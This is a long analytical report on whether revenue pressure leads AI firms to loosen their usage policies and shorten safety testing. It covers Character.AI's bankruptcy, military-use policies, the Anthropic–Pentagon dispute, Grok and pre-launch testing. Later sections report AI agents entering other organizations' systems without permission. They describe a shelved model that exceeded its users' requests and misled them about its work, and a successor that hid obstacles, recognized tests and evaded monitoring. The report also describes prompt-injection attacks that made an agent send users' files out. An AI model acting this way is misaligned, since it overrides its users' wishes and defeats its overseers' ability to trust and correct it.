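Bankruptcy may also leave injured people without compensation. Character.AI listed its assets and liabilities at $50 million to $100 million each, and it hopes to resolve all legal claims against it in the bankruptcy proceedings. Google's involvement in the families' lawsuits was therefore important because it could afford to pay.

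### Laws written for companions

California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, was one of the first laws specifically for companion chatbots. Operators must tell people they are talking to a machine if this isn't obvious, and must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. At least every three hours, they must also remind users they know are minors to take a break. Injured users can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

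An earlier version of the bill, as PYMNTS described it in August 2025, would also have banned reward systems that encourage use and required regular audits, but legislators dropped both provisions before passing it. The law therefore addresses some of the worst outcomes but leaves most of the commercial incentive in place. For example, a companion can still respond to an adult's goodbye by hinting at a secret to keep them talking.

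In September 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including Character.AI, Meta, OpenAI and xAI, to explain how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children. The commission used a power that lets it study an industry without accusing anyone of breaking the law. The companies' answers could expose internal data that researchers can't get, but the order doesn't require them to change anything.

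China's rules on human-like AI services, in force since July 15, 2026, address design more directly. In a December 2025 draft, the country's internet regulator told providers not to obstruct users who want to leave, to end the conversation when a user asks to stop, and to give a reminder after two hours of continuous use. The South China Morning Post reported in July that ByteDance and Alibaba would disable custom human-like agents as the rules approached. Both companies are rich, so they were responding to regulation rather than a shortage of money.

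More US state laws on chatbot safety take effect on January 1, 2027, and could bind whoever buys Character.AI, according to Jolyen's *US Attorneys General Oppose Character.AI Sale of Millions of Private Chats*. Such laws make a companion business less profitable, but they also stop a careful company from losing customers to less careful competitors.

### When a companion company fails

When a companion-AI company fails, its users' private conversations can be sold to pay creditors. Character.AI has more than 21 million US accounts, including over 2.1 million belonging to people who gave an age under 18. According to Engadget's *State AGs are trying to stop Character.AI*, 42 attorneys general opposed the sale of users' chats because nothing in the agreement limits what the buyer may do with them. Jones (2026) reports in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’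 Data* that a chatbot posing as a therapist promised a tester that whatever they shared would stay "just between you and me".

Character.AI replied in its sale announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), that the buyer will keep running the service and needs the chats so that people can continue using their accounts. It also promised not to transfer the accounts of users under 18. That is a reasonable defense of moving the data, but it doesn't answer the objection about what the buyer may do with it later. The company's privacy policy had long allowed it to disclose chats in a sale, CBS News reports, but few people are likely to have read the policy before confiding in a chatbot.

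Closing the service would protect the chats, but users would lose their companions. Some Character.AI users feared losing conversations that went back two years, according to Tom's Guide's *Character.AI files for bankruptcy*. They can download the text, but they may not be able to use it to recreate the character's behavior elsewhere. Even a partial change can hurt users. When Replika removed erotic role-play, some users reacted in ways that resembled grief, De Freitas and colleagues report. Communication researcher Jaime Banks found that when another companion app, Soulmate, closed in 2023, some users described the loss as a death, while others hardly minded.

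Embodied gave parents a letter to help them explain Moxie's shutdown to their young children. The company later released software that lets owners run the robot from their own computers, which was possible because customers already had it at home. Character.AI's users have nothing comparable, since its models and characters remain on computers the company controls.

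## Have AI firms loosened their usage rules for revenue?

A usage policy is the set of rules a developer publishes on how its models may be used, and every ban in it turns away some paying customers. Between January 2024 and February 2025, OpenAI, Meta and Google all relaxed their rules on military use. None of them was short of money, and the first contracts were small compared with their sales, though they may still have wanted the revenue. OpenAI also announced erotica for ChatGPT and then shelved it, partly because investors were uneasy. Elon Musk's xAI was more permissive about sexual content until regulators intervened.

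### Telling the motives apart

Companies rarely say that they changed a rule for money, so outsiders have to infer the motive from what happened around the change.

| Explanation | Evidence that would favor it |
|---|---|
| Revenue | Funding is tight, or the new customers could add noticeably to sales |
| Politics | Several firms change their rules after an election or a threat from officials, including firms that don't need the money |
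| National-security conviction | The firm also turns away customers linked to hostile states, or helps its own government without profit |
| User autonomy | Ordinary users get the new freedom, not just one large customer |
| Competition | The change follows a rival's |

These motives can overlap. Evidence that firms loosened their rules for revenue would not by itself support the pressure argument, which is that firms will loosen their rules most when capital is scarce.

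### The end of the military bans

| Company and date | Old rule | New rule |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No "weapons development" or "military and warfare" | No using the service to "develop or use weapons" |
| Meta, November 2024 | No "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications" | Same ban, but with an exemption for US defense agencies and their contractors |
| Google, February 2025 | No weapons or other technologies meant mainly to injure people | No list of banned uses, but a promise of human oversight and respect for international law |

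OpenAI dropped the words "military and warfare" from its usage rules without announcing it. The changelog in OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) records only that the company made its rules clearer and more specific to each service. A spokesperson quoted in The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for "Military and Warfare"* (2024) said that OpenAI wanted to pursue some national security work, and mentioned cybersecurity tools it planned to build with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency.

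OpenAI rewrote its policy partly to give users more autonomy. The new version promised people "the flexibility to use our services as you see fit", The Independent reported, and OpenAI opened a marketplace for customized chatbots the same day, according to OODA Loop. But hobbyists building chatbots didn't need a weaker rule on warfare. Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer who had written about military risks with OpenAI researchers, told The Intercept that the old wording ruled out military work, while the new wording emphasized flexibility and compliance with the law.

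A shortage of capital is an unlikely explanation. Investors were then preparing to buy OpenAI employees' shares at a valuation of more than $80 billion. In December 2024, two months after raising $6.6 billion, OpenAI went further and agreed to work with Anduril, a weapons maker, on defenses against drones.

Meta had even less to gain directly, since it gave its Llama models away. It opened them to US defense agencies three days after Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese military had used Llama to build a tool. That report gave Meta a political reason to show that its models also helped the United States. Meta announced the change the day before the 2024 presidential election, so Donald Trump's victory can't have prompted it. Meta may also have hoped for military business later, and in May 2025 it agreed with Anduril to develop headsets for soldiers.

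Google's change fits a political explanation better than a financial one. In 2018, after employees protested against its work on analyzing drone footage, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons. It removed the pledge two weeks after Trump took office, and told staff the next day that it was dropping its diversity hiring targets. Its parent company, Alphabet, had just reported a profit of $100 billion for 2024. Google's stated reason was that democracies should lead in AI and that companies and governments should work together on national security. Competition may also have mattered, since OpenAI and Meta had already begun allowing military uses of their models.

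Anthropic also loosened its rules in June 2024, when it introduced exceptions that let selected government agencies use Claude for purposes such as analyzing foreign intelligence. It kept its bans on weapons design and domestic surveillance.

### What the contracts are worth

*AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed deals worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses ranging from logistics to "warfighting".

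| Company | Annual revenue | $200 million as a share of revenue |
|---|---|---|
| Alphabet | Over $400 billion (2025) | Less than 0.05% |
| Anthropic | $14 billion (run rate, February 2026) | 1.4% |
| OpenAI | $13.07 billion (2025) | 1.5% |
| xAI | About $500 million (reported forecast for 2025) | About 40% |

The shares are upper limits, because each contract pays at most $200 million and the work may take more than a year. OpenAI would spend that amount in less than two days at the rate it expects to burn cash in 2026. The money would have made a noticeable difference only to xAI's accounts.

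But a first contract can lead to bigger ones. In 2018 Google stopped bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion over ten years, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would comply with its new principles. A billion dollars a year is only about 0.25% of Alphabet's present revenue, but it would have been almost 8% of OpenAI's revenue in 2025. Revenue is therefore a more plausible motive for the younger companies than for Google, provided they expected far more than the first contracts offered.

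### The limits Anthropic would not drop

Anthropic wanted to keep barring the Pentagon from using Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* explains that it would not let a private supplier decide how it used a tool it had bought. On February 27, 2026, Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply chain risk, a label the government had previously used only for foreign adversaries, and told military contractors to cut their ties with it.

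Anthropic's limits covered only two uses that it considered too dangerous, not all work with the military. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites a Washington Post report that a month later the military was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran.

Anthropic had a strong financial reason to give in. It warned that the label could cost it billions in lost business and damage to its reputation, according to TechRadar's *'Illegal and baseless'*. The potential loss was many times the value of the contract because many of Anthropic's other customers also work for the Pentagon. A government can therefore put a company under financial pressure by frightening away its customers, even when investors are generous.

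The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic's managers cared about these limits. So is their decision in September 2025 to stop serving companies under Chinese control. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said that cutting off firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party had cost several hundred million dollars in revenue.

But Anthropic could afford to refuse. It had raised $30 billion two weeks before the break with the Pentagon, and its annualized revenue grew from $14 billion that month to $81 billion by the end of October. The pressure argument is about what firms concede when they are short of money, so Anthropic's refusal doesn't count against it, though a refusal by a company with six months of cash left would.

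### OpenAI's different terms

OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks on the day the government turned against Anthropic. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three "red lines", which rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions.

The contract is less absolute than that list. It lets the department use OpenAI's models for "all lawful purposes", and forbids the models from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. Anthropic wanted a limit that would hold even where the law allowed the use. OpenAI replies that its contract refers to the laws and policies in force when it was signed, so the government can't loosen the terms by changing those laws and policies. OpenAI also runs the models only in the cloud, with its own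 filters and cleared staff involved.

The Intercept (2026) objected that nobody outside could check these claims while the contract stayed secret. On March 2, OpenAI published additional wording that bars deliberate surveillance of Americans, including with personal data bought from commercial sellers. It also said intelligence agencies such as the NSA would need a separate agreement. OpenAI tightened the terms only after announcing the deal, which suggests that public criticism had some effect. The Intercept later obtained papers that include a contract for OpenAI's classified work, but the government had blacked out much of the collection.

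OpenAI didn't need the money, since investors committed $110 billion to it that same week. Competition is a better explanation, because the government had just removed a rival from a market OpenAI wanted to enter. OpenAI says it made the deal for national security and to calm the dispute. It asked the government to offer all AI companies the same terms and opposed the label on Anthropic, and a company that only wanted its rival out of the way would not have done that. But OpenAI gave up little by making those requests, and it kept the deal when the government ignored its objection to the label.

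In July 2026 OpenAI published broader principles for national security work. They rule out systems that attack targets "without appropriate levels of human authorization", but do not require a person to approve every action. They also leave room for help with choosing targets and for offensive operations, subject to closer review. OpenAI says its February restrictions still apply to its existing Pentagon work, but the new principles give it more room in future contracts than February's outright prohibitions. It also supports legislation on the riskiest military uses, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

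OpenAI's public rules remain stricter. The policy in force since November 20, 2026, bans "weapons development, procurement, or use" and requires approval for any national security work. It also lets OpenAI exempt particular partners case by case. Exemptions therefore go to governments that negotiate for them and not to ordinary users, which counts against user autonomy as the reason for loosening the rules. Case-by-case exemptions also let a company loosen its rules for one customer without changing its published policy.

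OpenAI still gives up revenue under other parts of the same policy, which forbid using its models for real-money gambling and political campaigning, for example. But a stricter rule can also protect revenue. In October OpenAI spelled out its ban on using its models to help train competing ones. It says such training can pass on a model's abilities without its safeguards. That concern is reasonable, but the ban also makes it harder for rivals to build cheaper substitutes.

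### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the government had relied on two laws. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the label in March and ruled for Anthropic on four of its five claims on August 27. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that the government's measures were "illegal and baseless". She concluded that officials had punished the company for criticizing them. Days before declaring Anthropic a risk, Hegseth had proposed using emergency powers to force the company to provide its technology, which makes little sense if he thought the technology was dangerous.

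On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon under the second law. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the judges accepted that Anthropic had no bad motive but held that this law doesn't require one. According to the government's evidence, Claude had refused requests from researchers at one agency, and Anthropic had objected that a possible Pentagon operation would break its terms. The majority thought it reasonable to fear that a model might refuse to help during active operations.

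That reasoning could weaken safeguards even when money is plentiful, because it makes a developer's ability to restrict its model a reason to exclude the developer, whatever the restriction is for. OpenAI says it keeps full control over its own filters, so a future administration could raise the same objection to its models. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a brief in which 17 former officials from administrations of both parties warned that the ruling would discourage companies from adopting safeguards. They also called the label politically motivated, because Hegseth had announced it four days before he made the formal determination.

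On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. The government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed rulings that had favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

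In the meantime, the Pentagon can bar Anthropic from its own systems and from contractors' work for it. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported in September that officials expected to finish moving classified work to other suppliers within weeks. But the appeals ruling doesn't cover the rest of the government, as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) notes. By December 1 Anthropic was offering its cybersecurity model Mythos 5.2 to vetted public-sector security teams through Amazon's government cloud, according to unwire.hk's *Anthropic Claude 進駐美國政府雲端 即刻查出 12.9 萬漏洞* (2026). Anthropic had lost one large customer and kept both limits.

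### Erotica in ChatGPT

In August 2025 an interviewer asked Sam Altman for a decision that had been good for the world but bad for OpenAI's chances of winning. He replied that the company hadn't put a "sexbot avatar" in ChatGPT. Two months later he announced that ChatGPT would allow "erotica for verified adults" from December, on the principle of treating adults like adults. The plan then slipped repeatedly:

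- In December 2025, OpenAI moved the launch to the first quarter of 2026.
- In early March 2026 it postponed the launch again. A spokesperson quoted in Tom's Guide's *OpenAI delays ‘Adult Mode’ for ChatGPT* said that other work was "a higher priority for more users right now".
- Later that month it put the feature on hold indefinitely, Thubron, in *ChatGPT isn't getting spicier*, reports.
- In September 2026 the feature still had no launch date and ChatGPT still restricted erotic content, according to Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026).

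User autonomy is a more convincing explanation here than it was for military use, because ordinary adults would have gained the new freedom. Altman's earlier remark shows that he also saw sexual content as a way to grow. Competition probably mattered too, because xAI's chatbot, Grok, already offered such content. A shortage of capital was not a factor, since OpenAI was raising money easily when he made the announcement.

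Erotica could bring in more revenue than the first defense contracts. If it persuaded one in 200 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users to start paying $20 a month, it would bring in $1.4 billion a year, or almost 3% of OpenAI's revenue run rate in November 2026. This is an illustration, since nobody has published an estimate of the demand, and some of those users would cost more to serve than others.

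Revenue also helps explain why OpenAI stopped. Thubron reports that investors were worried about the feature and that OpenAI was turning toward business products. Less than a week earlier, it had dropped its video app Sora and a related $1 billion partnership with Disney. Republic World's *What Is ChatGPT's 'Erotic Mode'* also mentions investors' priorities and the risk to OpenAI's reputation with business customers. Investors seem to have favored caution because a scandal could have cost OpenAI more than erotica would earn. Under the pressure argument, they would have pushed the company toward whatever sold fastest.

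Safety also played a part. Ryan Beiermeister, then an OpenAI vice president responsible for product policy, opposed the feature. The company later fired her over an allegation of sex discrimination, which she denies, and said her opposition had nothing to do with the firing. OpenAI was also having trouble checking ages, as the age-prediction system it began introducing worldwide in January mistook some adults for teenagers. Mistaking teenagers for adults would be far more serious for an erotic chatbot.

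OpenAI has since tightened its rules for minors. On August 18 it launched a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17 that has stricter limits on sexual content, self-harm and violence, and is not allowed to suggest that it has personal feelings for the user. In *OpenAI built a safer ChatGPT, just not for you*, Elgan (2026) argues that OpenAI could give adults the same protection but doesn't because harmful features are profitable. This argument is weak for sexual content, which many adults want and can handle, but stronger for claims of personal feelings, which can make adults dependent too.

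OpenAI could still bring back the erotica feature without changing its rules. The policy in force since November forbids sexual violence, intimate content made without consent and anything sexual involving minors, but it does not ban erotica in general. Because OpenAI shelved the feature before its sales stalled, its next decision would test the argument about revenue pressure better than anything it did in 2025. If it revives the feature in 2027 while its age checks are no better and its revenue is still below target, financial pressure would be a likely reason.

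### Grok and the regulators

Musk's xAI, by contrast, made permissiveness a selling point. It gave Grok a "Spicy" mode for sexual images and video in August 2025, soon after launching its flirtatious companions. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of Musk's social network X found they could ask Grok to undress people in photos. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of sexualized images of children at 23,000 or more. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, extrapolated that figure from a sample of Grok's images.

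X first responded on January 9, 2026, by limiting image generation in Grok's replies to paying subscribers. The British government complained that this made creating unlawful images a premium service. X argued that paying users are easier to hold accountable, but within a week it said it would stop everyone from using Grok to undress real people in images on X. During the scandal, xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, so it was not short of capital. Musk had long promised a chatbot with fewer restrictions than its rivals, so his convictions and the wish to stand out from ChatGPT explain Grok's permissive settings at least as well as a need for cash does.

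Regulators caused much of the tightening that followed. Ofcom, the UK's communications regulator, opened an investigation into X in January. It can fine X up to 10% of its worldwide revenue or £18 million, whichever is greater, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). In October, Ofcom (2026) reported that it had gathered extensive evidence and would now decide whether X had broken the law. During the investigation, Ofcom also found that accounts without a verified age could sometimes reach pornography on X, and X changed its service in response.

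By then SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, had stopped UK users of the separate Grok app from viewing, generating or sharing pornographic content and had barred companions such as Ani from sexually explicit conversations there, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). The company, by then part of SpaceX, was still not short of capital, so neither the loosening nor the tightening of its rules tracked its access to money. The restrictions apply only in the UK, which suggests that the company was responding to the regulator and had not changed its mind about sexual content.

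In the first week of December 2026, the European Union began applying a ban on AI tools that digitally undress people, but the European Commission had still not finished its investigation of Grok. Vergnolle believes existing EU law should have helped prevent the scandal, and asks whether Europe needs more rules or should enforce the ones it has. Slow enforcement would matter more in a bust, because a company with a few months of cash has little reason to fear a fine that may arrive after it has failed.

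## Does revenue pressure shorten testing before launch?

A developer that needs revenue sooner can launch its next model earlier by testing it for less time. Employees and outside testers described such cuts at OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, when the company had plenty of money and was worried about Google. In September 2026, OpenAI shelved a flagship model that had done badly in safety tests. Its sales then stalled, but it still gave at least one outside group more than two weeks to examine the replacement. So far, competition explains the reported haste better than a shortage of money does, but OpenAI has never had to launch a model when it was about to run out of cash.

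### Between training and release

OpenAI first trains and tests a model in isolated computer systems, then lets employees use it for their work, and finally sells it to customers. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the model has to pass a safety review before it moves to the next stage. The company has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

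Capability tests measure how much harm a model could do. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets High and Critical levels of ability in cybersecurity, in biology and chemistry, and in AI self-improvement (speeding up the development of better AI). OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, the flagship model released on September 3, 2026, was the company's first to reach Critical in cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

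Alignment tests check whether a model does what people intend, such as staying within its instructions. OpenAI required a set of these tests before its own staff could use GPT-6 Astra. Outside groups then repeat some of the work. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI's accompanying report on testing, includes alignment tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and Apollo Research, a research organization.

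| Step | What it involves | How a company can save time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability tests | Trying the model on dangerous tasks | Run fewer tests, or test an unfinished version |
| Alignment tests | Checking that it obeys limits and reports honestly | Try fewer situations |
| Outside testing | Giving independent groups access | Let them in later |
| Safeguards | Training it to refuse, adding filters, testing again | Release it with a known fault |
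| Staged access | Selling to vetted customers first | Open it to everyone at once |

A company with more chips can shorten testing without harm by running the same automated tests in parallel. Running fewer tests makes rare faults easier to miss. According to MindStudio, a company that sells tools for building AI agents, GPT-6 Astra broke the rules of a simulated hacking exercise in 2 of 500 runs, even after researchers had made the rules more explicit. If the true rate is 0.4%, there is a 67% chance that 100 runs will show no violations. It takes about 750 runs to bring that chance below 5%.

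Repairs are harder to speed up than automated tests, because testers have to find a fault before developers can fix it, and then somebody has to test the new version. A hurried company would therefore probably save the most time by giving outside testers access late and skipping the last round of repairs.

### Customers, investors and rivals

A company may set an early launch date because a large customer is waiting, because it wants to show investors higher sales, or because a rival is about to release something better. These pressures overlap, since a rival's better model takes away customers. But a bust would increase the pressure to satisfy investors and customers, while rivals short of money might release new models less often. We can therefore learn little about how a company would act when short of cash from evidence that it hurried to beat a rival.

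People at the companies mostly blame rivals for the pressure to launch quickly. In September 2026 Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* described executives and researchers who felt they couldn't safely slow down alone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". These statements deserve some caution, because blaming a race is more flattering than blaming one's own sales targets, but the launches also suggest pressure from rivals.

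### Reports of haste

In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. One employee complained that the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams. According to the Wall Street Journal, executives wanted to release the model before Google's annual developer conference. OpenAI released it one day before the conference. The hurried launch doesn't explain GPT-4o's sycophancy, which came from an update almost a year later.

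The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had cut the time for testing from months to days. Testers of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, had six months, and one of them said that some dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months. For o3, a model due out later that April, some testers had less than a week. The newspaper also reported that testers often worked on earlier versions of a model, not the version customers would get. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, described its evaluation of o3 as relatively short.

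OpenAI told the Financial Times that automation had made its tests more efficient, which is plausible for part of the work. But automation doesn't answer the GPT-4 tester's point, because people can automate a test only once they know what to look for. OpenAI had just announced its large funding round of March 2025, so it wasn't hurrying for lack of capital. Other developers' safety reporting also fell short in this period. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just published a new safety report on AI development* notes that xAI missed its own deadline for a safety report and that companies sometimes published reports on new models months late or not at all.

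OpenAI's "code red" of December 2025 was also a response to Google. Altman declared it about two weeks after Google released Gemini 3, and OpenAI released GPT-5.2 ten days later. The Wall Street Journal reported that some employees had asked for more time to improve the model and that executives overruled them. Fidji Simo, the executive who announced ChatGPT's ads the following month, said that OpenAI had been working on GPT-5.2 for many months and that the code red was not why it came out that week.

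OpenAI's *Update to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025) describes the safety approach for GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two models before it. That suggests OpenAI used similar methods, but it doesn't show that testers had as many days. The employees' request also concerned the model's quality, so it is only indirect evidence about safety. The code red postponed OpenAI's work on ads, so the company was giving up early revenue to keep pace with a rival.

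Some companies have launched AI agents, which act on a user's behalf, with a known security flaw. When OpenAI released its web browser Atlas in October 2025, its head of security, Dane Stuckey, called prompt injection an unsolved problem. In these attacks, someone hides text on a web page to give the agent new instructions. Anthropic had faced the same problem that August with an agent for the Chrome browser. It limited the initial release to 1,000 subscribers and reported that about 11% of attacks in its tests still succeeded with its defenses on.

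Anthropic was quicker with Cowork, an agent for office work launched in January 2026, which its staff said they had built in about a week and a half. Within days, the security firm PromptArmor showed that hidden instructions could make Cowork send a user's files to an attacker. Anthropic had released Cowork as a preview and had warned of such attacks. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was short of capital when it launched these products.

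### Clauses about competitors

Both companies' safety frameworks allow for rivals being less careful. OpenAI's April 2025 revision lets it relax its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises first to confirm that the risks have changed, and to acknowledge the adjustment publicly. It must also judge that the adjustment doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

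Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy once committed it to pause training if its safeguards fell behind its models' capabilities. Version 3.0, in force since February 24, 2026, dropped that commitment. Semafor reported at the time that without a significant lead over its competitors, Anthropic no longer promises to pause. The 2024 version had already said that Anthropic might lower its required safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones.

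The argument for such clauses is that if a careful company stops alone, careless ones will continue and the world will be no safer. But one company's exception can lead to another's. If OpenAI relaxed a safeguard because xAI had none, a third company could cite OpenAI to justify doing the same. Each company also judges for itself whether the conditions for an exception are met.

Neither clause mentions money. Anthropic adopted version 3.0 less than two weeks after raising $30 billion, so financial distress doesn't explain the change. But a company that badly needed to launch would have more reason to decide that its rivals' actions allowed it to. A bust could have the opposite effect if it left Anthropic far ahead of its rivals, because its promise to pause would then apply.

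### The pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing got into other organizations' computer systems without permission. OpenAI paused some training of its most advanced models for two weeks while it improved its isolation and monitoring. It held back some larger reinforcement learning runs (which train a model by rewarding good results) for longer, and restarted one of them on August 28, according to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*. Anthropic said on August 31 that it had halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

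Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that after another incident in September, OpenAI stopped training its most powerful models, evaluating them and using them with tools until it had taken further precautions. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that by mid-November OpenAI had only recently resumed training, with the models cut off from the internet.

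These pauses delayed future models, but OpenAI withheld one it had planned to start selling in October. Boston 25 News' *OpenAI halts release of new artificial intelligence model amid safety concerns* (2026) reports that the company announced on September 28 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had got worse in two respects: it went beyond what users had asked for without checking with them, and it misled them about what it had done.

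In CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authority and avoiding "laziness" when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than its predecessors, so the model OpenAI held back was better at finishing hard jobs, which is much of what business customers pay for. The decision to hold it back is the best evidence against the view that a developer will always put revenue first.

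OpenAI could probably afford the sacrifice. Suppose the model would have raised its sales by 5% from the middle of October. At an annual run rate of $50 billion, going without a replacement until November 17 would have cost about $230 million, or less than two days of the company's cash burn. Any customers lost to rivals in the meantime would add to that cost. But OpenAI still had GPT-6 Astra to sell and kept updating its cheaper models, as OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published on October 7, and OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published on October 26, show.

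OpenAI also had selfish reasons for caution. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from training new models without independent oversight, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. OpenAI would have struggled to defend itself if it had released a model it knew to be deceptive and the model had then caused harm. It decided to cancel the release when it had more than $100 billion in hand and before the press reported that its sales had stalled. A developer with six months of cash might have chosen differently, because a delay can put such a company out of business, as in the earlier launch example.

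### GPT-6.2

On November 17, fifty days after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and a cheaper model, GPT-6.2 Sol. It had good commercial reasons to hurry, since its revenue was well below target, it was trying to complete a funding round, and Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents the new flagship as a model for professionals and lists a developer price 20% below that of GPT-6 Astra.

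Having a reason to hurry doesn't show that OpenAI rushed, and fifty days may have been enough for a repair. According to Engadget, OpenAI planned to keep the same base model, find the root cause of the faults and use reinforcement learning to reward the right behavior, so it presumably didn't have to train a new model from scratch. The gap between flagships also grew, from 56 days between OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and GPT-6 Astra to 75 days between GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra.

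OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) on the day of the release. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the card's main findings. On most alignment tests, particularly those of agents at work, the two new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had found better than its predecessor at staying within its authorized scope. This suggests OpenAI had largely fixed the first of GPT-6.1's faults.

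OpenAI had not fully fixed the second fault. The new models were more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when they reported on their work, and the card has a section on "blocker deception". This resembles the fault that helped stop GPT-6.1 Astra. It may be much milder, but OpenAI's headline comparison is with GPT-6 Astra, so it doesn't show how much the new models improved on the shelved one. OpenAI evidently decided that some dishonesty about obstacles was tolerable in November. The card doesn't show whether it would have decided the same if its sales had been on target.

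The card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognizing tests and was better at evading some of OpenAI's monitoring. Thezvi argues that similar scores may mean OpenAI is losing ground, because a model that recognizes a test may behave well only during the test. If he is right, more days of the same testing would not help much.

Several outside groups examined the model. The UK AI Security Institute and the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills, while Sequitur Research and the biosecurity group SecureBio tested its knowledge of biology. Their findings differed. Sequitur found large improvements in biology, for example, while SecureBio found a mixture of gains and losses. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates of its work:

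| Date in 2026 | Event | Days before release |
|---|---|---|
| October 26 | SecureBio gets access | 22 |
| October 30 | It reports its first findings | 18 |
| November 6 | It receives updated versions meant for launch | 11 |
| November 13 | It delivers its final report | 4 |
| November 17 | OpenAI releases the model | 0 |

The early start gave OpenAI more time to fix a weakness before launch. SecureBio tested a version without the separate filters that normally surround the model and found that it rarely refused requests for help in evading biosecurity screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every such request. Versions with all their safeguards had refused throughout, so the fix restored a second layer of protection behind the filters. If SecureBio had received access only a week before the release, OpenAI would have had three days between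 the first findings and the launch.

This is good evidence against extreme haste in one area of testing, but weaker evidence about the other areas, including the alignment tests that matter most after GPT-6.1. OpenAI also received SecureBio's final report only four days before the launch, which would have left little time to deal with a serious new problem.

OpenAI widened access to GPT-6.2 in steps. Geekweek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić* reports that a version for ordinary conversation reached paying ChatGPT users about a week after the first release, and that OpenAI gave no date for people on the free plan or Go. Earlier flagships also came out gradually. Thezvi's *GPT-5.6*, written before that model's general release, says OpenAI let only approved users try it at first. Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra* reports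 that some cybersecurity customers got GPT-6 Astra before other paying customers. Staged access limits the damage from faults that testers missed. It also saves computing power and gives people a reason to subscribe, so a company short of money might want to keep some of the limits.

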